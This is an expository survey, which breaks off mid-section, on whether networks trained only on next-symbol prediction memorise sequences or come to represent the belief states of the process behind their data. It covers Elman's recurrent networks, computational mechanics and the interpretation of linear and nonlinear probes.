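# What agents trained only to predict come to represent, and how this differs from memorising sequences

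## Prediction as the only training signal, and what a learner could store

In predictive learning, a machine learning system receives a stream of data and adjusts itself only to reduce the error in its predictions of what comes next. The stream may be text, the moves of a board game, or images from a camera travelling through a room. Nobody labels the data, and the system receives no reward for good results. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained this way. Researchers disagree about whether a trained system holds a store of sequences and statistics or something organised like the process that produced the data.

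A predictive learner in the strict sense is a system whose parameters change only to lower prediction error. A chatbot's network fits this definition only during its first stage of training. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that in a later stage, human feedback trains a reward function, which then produces the data that trains the model.

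### How training on prediction error works

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the network takes in the tokens so far and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Then the real next token arrives, and the loss depends on how much probability the network had given it:

loss = −log₂ p(next token | tokens so far)

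If the learner assigns a probability of one half to the symbol that occurs, its loss is 1 bit. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. The average loss over the stream is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error for symbols. For continuous signals such as pixel brightness, the usual measure is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

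The lowest reachable cross-entropy is often well above zero. For a fair coin, it is 1 bit per toss, and a predictor that assigns heads more than 50% has a higher average loss in the long run than one that stays at 50%. So the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones.

The network computes its probabilities with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each parameter, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training moves every parameter a small step in the downhill direction:

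new value = old value − (step size × slope)

Training repeats this process with each new batch of text, many thousands of times for a large model. The procedure doesn't specify what the parameters should encode. Two networks with the same loss can compute their predictions in quite different ways, so the loss alone doesn't settle whether a network has memorised sequences or learned something more general.

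Two network designs recur in this research. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and passes its internal state from each step to the next, so that state must hold everything it keeps about earlier items. A transformer, the design behind current language models, lets each position in the sequence draw directly on all earlier positions. Each position has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its result to that vector. In both designs, activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the network's parameters stay fixed after training. Most claims about what a network "represents" are about its activations, and researchers often test these claims with a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen variable from the activations.

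Unlike a passive predictor, an agent affects what data it receives through its actions. A language model in training receives the next token of the document whatever it predicted, while a simulated animal that turns left sees what is on the left. The animal's predictor therefore takes the upcoming movement as an extra input and predicts the next sensation from that and past sensations. Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, reserves the term "world model" for much the same thing, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Because an agent's data depends on its actions, one that always faces a blank wall will have very low prediction error but no information about the rest of the room.

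### Four kinds of stored content

The simplest thing a learner could store is the training sequences themselves. The standard example is a lookup table, which pairs each context with its continuation. Philosophers have used such tables for decades to distinguish what a system does from how it does it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the best-known example, Ned Block's "Blockhead" of 1981, an imaginary machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. This is rote memorisation, and it doesn't help with a sequence that isn't in the list.

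A learner could also store local statistics, such as how often each symbol occurs or which symbol tends to follow which. N-gram models, an older kind of language model, store only these statistics. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes them as predicting each word from a short run of preceding words, usually five or fewer. Unlike memorised sequences, local statistics carry over to new sentences, which are mostly made of familiar pairs and triples. But they miss any dependency longer than the run of words they cover.

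A learner could either memorise details of its training sources or learn a rule that also works on new ones. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) generated training data from a fixed set of random Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can predict this data by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and retrieving that chain's transition probabilities from its parameters. Or it can count how often each symbol has followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a method that also works on chains that were not in the training data.

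Urns make the trade-off easy to compute. Suppose a learner trains on draws from two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, the rest blue in both. If it stores the two urns and then sees three reds in a row, it can be almost certain which urn it faces, and it predicts red at about 90%. A learner that only counts, starting from one imaginary ball of each colour, predicts (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. Storing the urns helps because recognising a known urn takes less data than estimating an unknown proportion. But suppose the balls come from a new urn with 70% red, and 70 of the first hundred are red. The counting learner predicts 71/102, just under 70%. The learner with two stored urns settles on the 90% urn, by far the better fit of the two, and keeps predicting red at about 90% however many more balls it sees.

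That learner is hard to classify as either memorising or representing structure. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call it the "memorizing predictor", and Gibson and colleagues likewise speak of memorisation. The term fits in one sense, because the parameters have to hold the details of each training source. But the learner need not have met the particular sequence before. It treats different histories alike when they point to the same source, so its activations are organised by the variables of the process behind the data, which is what people usually mean by a structured representation. It therefore does not memorise by rote, but it still fails when the source is new. Testing on new sequences from the training sources will expose a lookup table, but exposing this learner's limits requires new sources.

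### A worked example: the Zero-One-Random process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) illustrate their theory with a process small enough to work out by hand. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The process has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle, and an observer sees only the bits. Once the observer knows the current position, two of every three symbols are certain and the third is a coin toss, so the lowest possible loss is a third of a bit per symbol.

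A lookup table for strings of length 3n needs 3·2ⁿ entries, because a string can begin at any of the three phases and contains n random bits. That is 3,072 entries for length 30 and over three million for length 60. A learner that tracks the phase needs three states at any length.

The table and the phase tracker predict equally well on the strings the table holds, so loss on those strings cannot distinguish them. But a learner that had stored only half of the 3,072 strings would have no basis for predicting the other half, whereas the phase tracker would predict them as well as the rest.

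Local statistics fall in between, and how well they predict depends on the length of the window. Zeros and ones are equally common overall, so a predictor that stores only those frequencies has an average loss of one bit per symbol. One that stores how often each symbol follows a 0 or a 1 does slightly better, with an average loss of 0.92 bits. Two-thirds of all 0s are the fixed 0, which always comes before a 1, and the rest are random bits, which always come before a 0. The next symbol after a 0 is therefore a 1 with probability two-thirds, and the next symbol after a 1 is a 0 with the same probability. A predictor with a window of three symbols does as well as possible, because only six triples ever occur and each belongs to exactly one phase.

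| What the learner stores | Entries or states | Average loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| What follows each single symbol | 2 | 0.92 |
| What follows each triple | 6 | 0.33 |
| What follows each 30-symbol string | 3,072 | 0.33 |
| The current phase | 3 | 0.33 |

The six-entry table shows why "mere statistics" and "structure" can't be simply contrasted. For this process, statistics over a short window predict as well as phase tracking does, on strings of any length. The two methods differ in their predictions only when the data contain dependencies longer than the window, and much of the experimental work on this question consists of finding such data.

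### Elman's recurrent networks

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman ran the first well-known experiments of this kind. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he trained small recurrent networks to predict the next item in a stream, then examined their activations.

One of Elman's tasks was close to the Zero-One-Random process with the random and predictable bits swapped. Each pair of random bits was followed by their exclusive-or (1 if the two differ, 0 if they match). After 600 passes through 3,000 bits, the error dropped at every third bit, as it should. But the network was predicting the exclusive-or of the last two bits at *every* position, including those where the next bit was random, so it had learned the local rule without learning to track its position in the three-bit cycle. This was not visible in the averaged error curve, and Elman found it only by looking at the individual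 outputs.

In another task, consonants came in random order, but each was always followed by the same vowels, such as one *a* after *b* and two *i*'s after *d*. Elman tested the network on a new sequence that followed the same rules but had the consonants in a different random order. Error was low on the vowels and high on the consonants, which were unpredictable. A network that had only memorised the training sequence could not have predicted the vowels in the new one.

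In the best-known simulation, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a 29-word vocabulary and joined them into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words. The network received each word as a vector with a single bit switched on, so the input contained no information that *cat* has more in common with *mouse* than with *smash*. After six passes through the stream, the network could not predict exactly which word came next, since the sentences were random, but its outputs were close to the true probabilities of the possible next words, with a root-mean-square error of 0.053.

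Elman then recorded the activations for every word in its context, averaged them word by word, and grouped the averages by similarity. Verbs separated from nouns. Among the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. A colleague warned him that averaging could create such groups without any learning, because the activations depend so heavily on the preceding words. Elman therefore clustered all the individual patterns as well, and reported that none landed in the branch of the wrong word. (Running the same analysis on an untrained network would be a more direct check.)

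He also replaced *man* throughout a new set of sentences with *zog*, a word that the network had never received, and switched learning off. The activations for *zog* had the same position relative to the other words as those for *man* had. The network had stored nothing about *zog*, so the information came from the words around it. This counts against rote memorisation, but local statistics could still explain it, because in sentences of two or three words a record of which kinds of word follow which would be enough.

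Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's network on strings from a finite-state grammar, which is a set of nodes connected by labelled arrows. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly. A companion paper, *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, reports that when the network had as few internal units as the task allowed, its activations came to correspond to the grammar's nodes, but that a network could recognise the strings perfectly without this correspondence.

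### Two views of what good prediction implies

Sutskever took a strong view of predictive success in his interview with Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He argued that to compress the statistics of text, a learner has to capture whatever in the world generates them. Much of that is people, so a good enough predictor would have to capture their thoughts, feelings and ideas.

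Bender, Gebru and colleagues hold the opposing view. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and without reference to meaning. They argue that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the output seems coherent because readers habitually look for intent behind words. Their claim is about surface regularities and doesn't require rote memorisation, since a "stochastic parrot", as they call such a model, can produce sentences that nobody has written before.

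Views have since become more varied. Mitchell distinguishes between retrieval from a memorised store, brittle rules of thumb, and robust world models, and counts Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun among those who favour "approximate retrieval". She also reports a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) favours "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules that don't add up to a consistent whole, and groups Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah with Sutskever. The psychologist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, goes further than most and denies that a language model stores any facts.

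Sutskever's argument depends on the network predicting "well". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to credit the program with a model of the game. Perfect prediction on a fixed set of inputs is therefore not enough. The argument also needs the premise that the data are too varied for any table the network could hold. The count of 3·2ⁿ shows why that premise is often reasonable, but it rules out only the big table, not the six-entry one. The argument from training data also has a gap. The network receives only word forms and a score for predicting them, but that doesn't determine how it predicts them. If tracking something behind the words lowers the loss, training can push the parameters towards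 tracking it, even though no token names it.

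## Theory: what good prediction requires a learner to keep track of

An ideal predictor, one that gives the true probability of every next symbol, helps show what a learner would have to track to lower its loss. Before transformers existed, physicists studying chaotic systems had worked out most of what such a predictor must track, in a field called computational mechanics.

### Histories with the same future

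Two histories are equivalent when every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other. In the Zero-One-Random process, the histories 00 and 100 are equivalent because both are followed by the fixed 1, then a random bit, then the fixed 0, and so on. A predictor can treat these two histories alike without losing accuracy, but it will make worse forecasts if it treats 00 and 01 alike.

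Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together histories that give the same probabilities for the future, and call these groups causal states. They prove that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the whole history, and that no other summary of the past predicts as well with less memory. Any summary that predicts as well with as little memory must group histories the same way, except for histories that have probability zero.

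In *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, Shalizi and Shalizi define a sufficient statistic, an older term from statistics, as a function of the past that keeps all the information the past holds about the future. The complete history is trivially sufficient. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, and the equivalence classes have this property. People arguing about what a predictor must represent often assume that a sufficient representation is also minimal, but an accurate predictor can keep more information than it needs.

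The classes also leave out anything that never affects the data. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and walks to the other of two tables after every tail. The table is a hidden state, and an observer who knew the starting table could follow it from the tosses. But the coin is fair at both tables, so all histories are equivalent and there is only one class. Training on prediction alone does not reward a learner for tracking the table.

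### Belief states and the update rule

An observer who knows exactly how a process works usually still can't see which hidden state it is in. The best substitute is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state given the symbols so far. Shai and colleagues write the update as:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

The formula applies Bayes' rule each time a symbol x arrives. The current belief, η (eta), is a row of probabilities with one entry per hidden state. T(x) is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying η by T(x) gives a new row, whose entries are the probabilities of seeing x and ending up in each state. Multiplying that row by **1**, a column of ones, adds up its entries, which gives the probability that the observer assigned to x before it arrived. Dividing the row by this sum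 gives the new belief, η′, whose entries add up to 1.

For the Zero-One-Random process, the belief is (a, b, c), the probabilities that the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit comes next. If a 0 arrives, either it was the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 comes next, or it was the random bit, which is 0 half the time, and the fixed 0 comes next. The new belief is therefore (c/2, a, 0), divided by its sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. By the same reasoning, a 1 gives (c/2, 0, b) before division.

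An observer who has seen nothing starts from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is a 1, the entries become (1/6, 0, 1/3). Dividing them by their sum, 1/2, gives the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next symbol is a 0, the entries become (1/3, 1/3, 0), and dividing by their sum, 2/3, gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). The observer now knows that the next symbol is one of the fixed symbols and not the random bit, but doesn't know which fixed symbol it is.

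In the opposite order, 0 and then 1, the observer becomes certain that the random bit comes next. The 0 leads to (1/3, 2/3, 0). The 1 then leaves (0, 0, 2/3), and dividing by the total gives (0, 0, 1).

| Symbols seen | Belief (fixed 0, fixed 1, random) | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Probability that the symbol after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
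| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Every longer string leads to one of these seven beliefs, and three symbols are always enough for certainty. No two rows have the same pair of forecasts, so in this process each belief state is its own equivalence class.

### Why predicting takes more than generating

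The generator of this process has three states, while its observer goes through seven. Shai and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that a predictor has to learn how the process works and then, on each new sequence, work out which state the process is in. A network that contained only a copy of the generator could produce realistic sequences, but it couldn't predict sequences it hadn't produced itself.

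With the Zero-One-Random process the extra work ends after three symbols, but for some other processes it never ends. Take a machine with two states, A and B. In A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, also with equal probability. Running this machine takes only a coin and a marker for the current state, but predicting its output is harder. After a 0, the machine must be in A. Each 1 after that makes B more likely, and by the update rule the probability of B after n ones is n/(n + 1). The probability that the next symbol is a 0 is half of that, so it starts at zero and rises to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. An exact predictor therefore has to count the ones since the last 0, with no upper limit.

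The trouble comes from state A, where the emitted 1 doesn't reveal which state follows. In the Zero-One-Random process, the current state and the symbol together fix the next state, so an observer who becomes certain stays certain. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) studies generators that lack this property, some of which require an observer to track more than an endless count. It describes a generator with two states and two symbols whose possible beliefs form a Cantor set. One such set is what remains after removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It has too many points to fit even in an infinite list. The paper reports that finite generators of this general kind normally lead to infinitely many belief states.

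No real network can store infinitely many beliefs exactly, but it can approximate them. After ten ones, the two-state machine emits a 0 with probability 10/22, and after eleven with probability 11/24, so a network that treats the two cases as the same predicts almost as well. In other cases, the memory needed for exact prediction is large relative to the benefit. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, compared the minimal memory needed to predict and to generate streams of bits in which each bit depends only on the one before. The difference was greatest when the bits were nearly independent. If each bit repeats the last one with probability 0.51, an exact predictor must remember a full bit, which lowers its loss by only about 0.0003 bits per symbol. Training would put very little pressure on a network to store that bit.

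### Identical next-symbol forecasts with different futures

In three rows of the table (before any data, after 10 and after 01), the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2. The probability that the symbol after it is 0 differs between these rows, at 1/2, 1/4 and 1 respectively. It is 1/4 after 10 because the next symbol must be the fixed 1 (probability 1/2) and the random bit after it must be 0 (also 1/2). Neither a network's next-symbol output nor a test of next-symbol accuracy at that point can therefore show whether the network distinguishes these three situations.

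If a recurrent network passes only its current state forward, merging the three situations soon makes its predictions worse. Suppose the network is in the same state in all three, and then a 0 arrives. It can make only one prediction, but the right probability of another 0 is 1/3 if the stream had just begun, zero if it had produced 10, and 1 if it had produced 01.

Shalizi and Shalizi show that a summary sufficient for predicting the next symbol is sufficient for the whole future if its next value can be computed from its current value and the new symbol alone. A learner can then predict a symbol, update the summary, predict again, and multiply the probabilities to get the probability of any future sequence. Without this property, the summary need not be sufficient for longer forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if only the next L symbols matter, a predictor can merge histories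 whose predictions differ only after those symbols, which saves memory without reducing accuracy.

In the interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers says that predicting the next token as well as possible implies predicting the entire future as well as possible. This is true of the predictor as a whole, because if its next-token probabilities are right after every history, multiplying them gives the right probability for every continuation. But the activations at a single position may not contain all the information needed to predict the entire future, because a system that can consult the past again at each step may leave information out of its present state and recover it one step later.

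### What the lowest loss does and doesn't fix

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that a network can reach the lowest possible loss only if the vector feeding its output layer determines the true next-token probabilities. Such a network must therefore separate histories that have different next-token probabilities. In the Zero-One-Random process, this means separating histories into at least five groups, compared with seven in the full theory.

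By Shalizi and Crutchfield's Refinement Lemma, a predictor that is right about the whole future must keep all seven equivalence classes separate, though it may divide them further. Each of its states lies within a single class, ignoring histories of probability zero. The lookup table with 3,072 entries is an extreme case. Each of its 30-symbol strings belongs to one phase of the cycle, so the table splits three classes into 3,072 pieces. Someone who knew the process could compute the phase from any entry, but the table does not group the entries that share a phase.

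Two networks that group histories correctly can still differ internally. Hong argues that if you apply any invertible linear transformation to the final vectors and build its inverse into the output layer, the two cancel and every token probability stays the same. So no single number in the network needs to equal the probability of a hidden state, and a search for "the neuron that holds the phase" may find nothing in a network that tracks the phase perfectly.

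A transformer's final vector at each position also need not hold everything required for later predictions, because later positions can attend to all earlier tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two strings, ACA and BCB, each with probability 1/2. The best possible predictor loses one bit on the first letter and nothing afterwards. Since C follows both A and B, the network can have the same final vector after either letter. When C arrives, the network attends to the first letter, computes different vectors for AC and BC, and predicts the last letter perfectly. It therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, even though its final vector after the first letter did not record which letter that was.

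(Hu and colleagues use "belief state" more loosely than Shai and colleagues do, for any vector from which one could sample the rest of the string. In other words, they mean a sufficient statistic. A vector that spelled out the whole history would count.)

Training a network to predict several tokens ahead doesn't necessarily help. Hu and colleagues' second example has four equally likely strings: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters match after D and differ after S. But in both cases, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts the two positions separately can therefore use the same vector for D and S without making its predictions worse. Only a joint prediction of both letters would reveal the difference.

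Both examples show that an optimal network can merge the histories, but training may not find such a network. The merging may also happen only at the last step before the output. Shai and colleagues expect distinctions that don't matter for the next token to disappear at that step but remain in earlier layers. In some cases, trained transformers do represent the full geometry of beliefs, which is consistent with the theorems but doesn't follow from them.

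### Training a network to predict its own next state

If the token loss doesn't force the final vector to carry a belief, a second loss might. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a small extra network alongside the transformer to predict its next final vector from its current one and the next token. (A "latent" is an internal vector of this kind.) They prove that if the token predictions and the vector predictions are both perfect, the final vector is sufficient for predicting the whole future.

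The strings ACA and BCB show why. If A and B share a vector, the extra network gets the same input when C follows A as when C follows B. It can't predict two different next vectors from one input, so its error stays above zero until the transformer separates A from B. Training thus imposes Shalizi and Shalizi's condition about computing the next value from the current one. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adds the same loss to a language model for the same reason and discards the extra network after training.

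Despite its title, *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) does not seem to contradict this, because its learner must predict the next latent from the current one without receiving the next observation. The next latent is then partly random, and minimising squared error recovers only its average. If that average is a linear function of the current latent, possibly with a constant added, applying the learned function repeatedly gives the right average any number of steps ahead. Otherwise, the method can fail at the second step.

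In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, each value is the square of the last plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If the process starts at 0, the average next value is 0, and the square of 0 is 0, so applying the learned function twice forecasts 0. But the actual next value will be above or below 0, its square will be positive either way, and the true average two steps ahead is 1. Teoh and colleagues avoid this problem because their extra network receives the token. An ordinary transformer's next vector isn't random once the tokens are given, so the network doesn't have to average over different possible vectors.

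Errors can grow with forecast length even when a model has learned the process well. Wang and colleagues also simulated a process in which each value is 0.9 times the last plus noise. The learned coefficient was 0.9001, but the mean squared error rose from 0.998 at one step to 5.10 at sixteen. A forecaster that used the true coefficient did no better. Each step adds unpredictable noise, so with noise of variance 1, the unavoidable error at sixteen steps is (1 − 0.9³²)/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.08.

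A different simulation did expose a missing state. A point moved around a circle, and the learner saw only one of its coordinates, with a little noise. It takes two successive values to tell whether the coordinate is rising or falling, so the learner needed some of the past to work out the state. Using the current value alone, its error sixteen steps ahead was 0.778. With the last eight values, the error fell to 0.056, even when Wang and colleagues trained the learner only on one-step prediction.

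Hong gives counterexamples showing that a low token loss doesn't guarantee a low latent loss, or the reverse. In the first, the latent has two parts. One holds everything needed to predict the next token. The output layer doesn't use the other, which drifts at random with variance ρ at each step. The token predictions are optimal, but running the latent forward by itself for H steps, using the best prediction for the first part and leaving the second unchanged, gives a squared error of Hρ from the drift. Some recent language models run their internal state forward for several steps without emitting a token, and a low token loss doesn't guarantee that those steps go well. In the second counterexample, the latent never changes. It is perfectly predictable, so its latent loss is zero, but its token forecasts can't be better than forecasts based on overall token frequencies.

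### Closing the route back to the history

One could also build the system so that it can't consult the past. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, did this with text-based games, in which the player sees only short descriptions while the software keeps a full record of the true state. A language model reads the history and summarises the situation as a list of facts. In the strict version, later predictions use only this summary and the player's action. In the leaky version, the model can also read the history.

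Gao and colleagues prove that if the strict version predicts the next observation perfectly, its summary must be sufficient for that observation. Otherwise, two histories with different correct predictions could produce the same summary, and the model would get at least one wrong. The leaky version has no such guarantee, because it could produce the same meaningless summary every time and still predict perfectly from the history.

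The experiments fit this account. Gao and colleagues scored the models' predictions and summaries from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and invented facts. On observations in the game TextWorld that depended on four or more facts, the largest model predicted about equally well in both versions, scoring 0.693 in the leaky one and 0.706 in the strict one. But the strict version's summaries matched the game's true state better, scoring 0.531, a quarter higher than the leaky version's 0.425. Closing the leak may not explain the whole gap, however, because the training used reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for compact summaries in the strict version. The proof also covers only the next observation, and it allows the summary to contain any amount of surplus information.

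By this standard, a recurrent network is strict and a transformer is leaky at every position. A transformer's activations at all positions, if counted together as its state, are sufficient, but only in the way that a complete history is, since they still include the tokens themselves.

For agents that act, *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves a much stronger result under much stronger assumptions: minimising latent prediction error recovers the true state and the way actions change it, up to a rotation or reflection. The theorem requires a state with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, linear dynamics, observations that each determine the state completely, and a condition on how predictable the state is. Because each observation determines the state, the learner never has to infer it from earlier observations, which is the main difficulty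 of predicting from partial data. The theorem also requires enough variety in the agent's actions within each state. If an agent nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, the data contain little about the alternatives, so its predictor can have a small training error but large errors about the effects of other actions.

### What a low average loss can hide

Unlike an ideal predictor, a trained network can have a low average loss and still fail at the one step that requires working out the problem's structure. Hu and colleagues tested this on star graphs, which have several arms meeting at a centre. The network receives a list of the connections, the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. The first step is hard because the network has to work out which arm leads to the goal. After that, it only has to copy the one onward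 connection from each node.

Standard transformers trained on next-token prediction learned to copy but chose the first step at random, so with two arms they got at most half the paths right. If each arm has twenty nodes, a network that guesses the first step and copies the rest has an average loss of only about a twentieth of a bit per token along the path. Hu and colleagues prove that once copying is perfect, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, which is notoriously hard for gradient-based training. Their own design, which also learns to predict the token *before* a given ending, solved every kind of graph they tried.

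Low prediction error therefore doesn't by itself show whether a learner has learned the structure of a process or memorised sequences from it. Testing on new strings can reveal that a lookup table is incomplete. But on the Zero-One-Random process, a network that carries the phase forward and a transformer that recomputes the phase from its input at every position would predict new strings equally well. They would differ in their activations.

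## Decoding a variable from a network's activations, and what that proves

Researchers usually look for such a difference in activations by training a probe. They have used probes to argue that language models represent the grammar of a sentence, the location of a city or the truth of a statement. But a high probe score is hard to interpret, because several things besides a structured representation can produce one.

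### How researchers train and test a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 family of language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, which gave 4,096 numbers per place in the smallest model. They then trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers.

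A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting it means finding the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the activations, with one row per place, and Y holds the true coordinates. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The language model's parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained.

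The researcher then tests the probe on places left out of the fitting. For continuous variables the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. Probes trained on Llama-2's activations to predict the coordinates of places around the world reached 0.88 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.91 for the one with 70 billion. An R² of 0.91 leaves 9% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is still about 30% of the standard deviation of the coordinates.

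A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. If a network keeps two random bits in two separate activations, a nonlinear probe can decode their exclusive-or, but a linear probe can't. In this example the probe computes the exclusive-or itself, because the network never did. Many researchers prefer linear probes for this reason. The choice made little difference in the geography experiment, where a nonlinear probe with 256 internal units raised the larger model's score only from 0.911 to 0.926. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents location linearly.

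### Control tasks and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can do by itself by giving probes a task that they could solve only by memorising. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. If *dog* drew label 12, it had label 12 in every sentence. Nothing about English links *dog* to label 12, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label.

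They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 internal units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 internal units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes do equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe memorises arbitrary labels so well that its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes can memorise too: this one got 71% of the random labels right. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have scored higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

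Another baseline is to run the same probe on a network with random parameters. Random layers rarely destroy the information in their input, so different words still produce different vectors, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from random features. The relevant measure is therefore how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the untrained one. Even that comparison can be uninformative if the probe is complex enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match a randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher has in mind.

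### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing activations for information is nearly pointless if "information" is meant in its strict sense. A network computes its activations from the sentence, and processing can't add information, so the activations can't hold more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. They also can't hold less, as long as no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, because the sentence could then be recovered from the vectors. Under that condition, we know without an experiment that the activations contain as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

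On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a "false dichotomy" when they ask whether the representation encodes structure or the probe learned the task. Researchers should use the strongest probe available, since it gives the best estimate of the information present. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the control task gives each word a fixed label, whereas an English word such as *love* can be a noun or a verb. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

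The theorem concerns the amount of information, not its arrangement. The lookup table of 3,072 strings holds full information about the phase but doesn't group the strings that share a phase. Only a limited probe tests for that grouping. Pimentel and colleagues agree that a similar property, which they call ease of extraction, is worth measuring, but say that the number of layers in a probe measures it poorly. A later proposal, described by Belinkov and by Barez and colleagues, is to count the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The count is higher when the probe needs a complicated rule or a lot of training data.

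A more practical problem is that most of what the probes decoded in their experiments was already available from the words alone. They compared BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It always gave more about grammatical relations between words, but never by more than about 12%.

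### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. Let T be the variable to decode and I everything the network receives. Let O be some restricted part or description of that input, which the researcher should choose before looking at the probe's score. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O alone, and the ceiling is the best that any predictor could reach from I:

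floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

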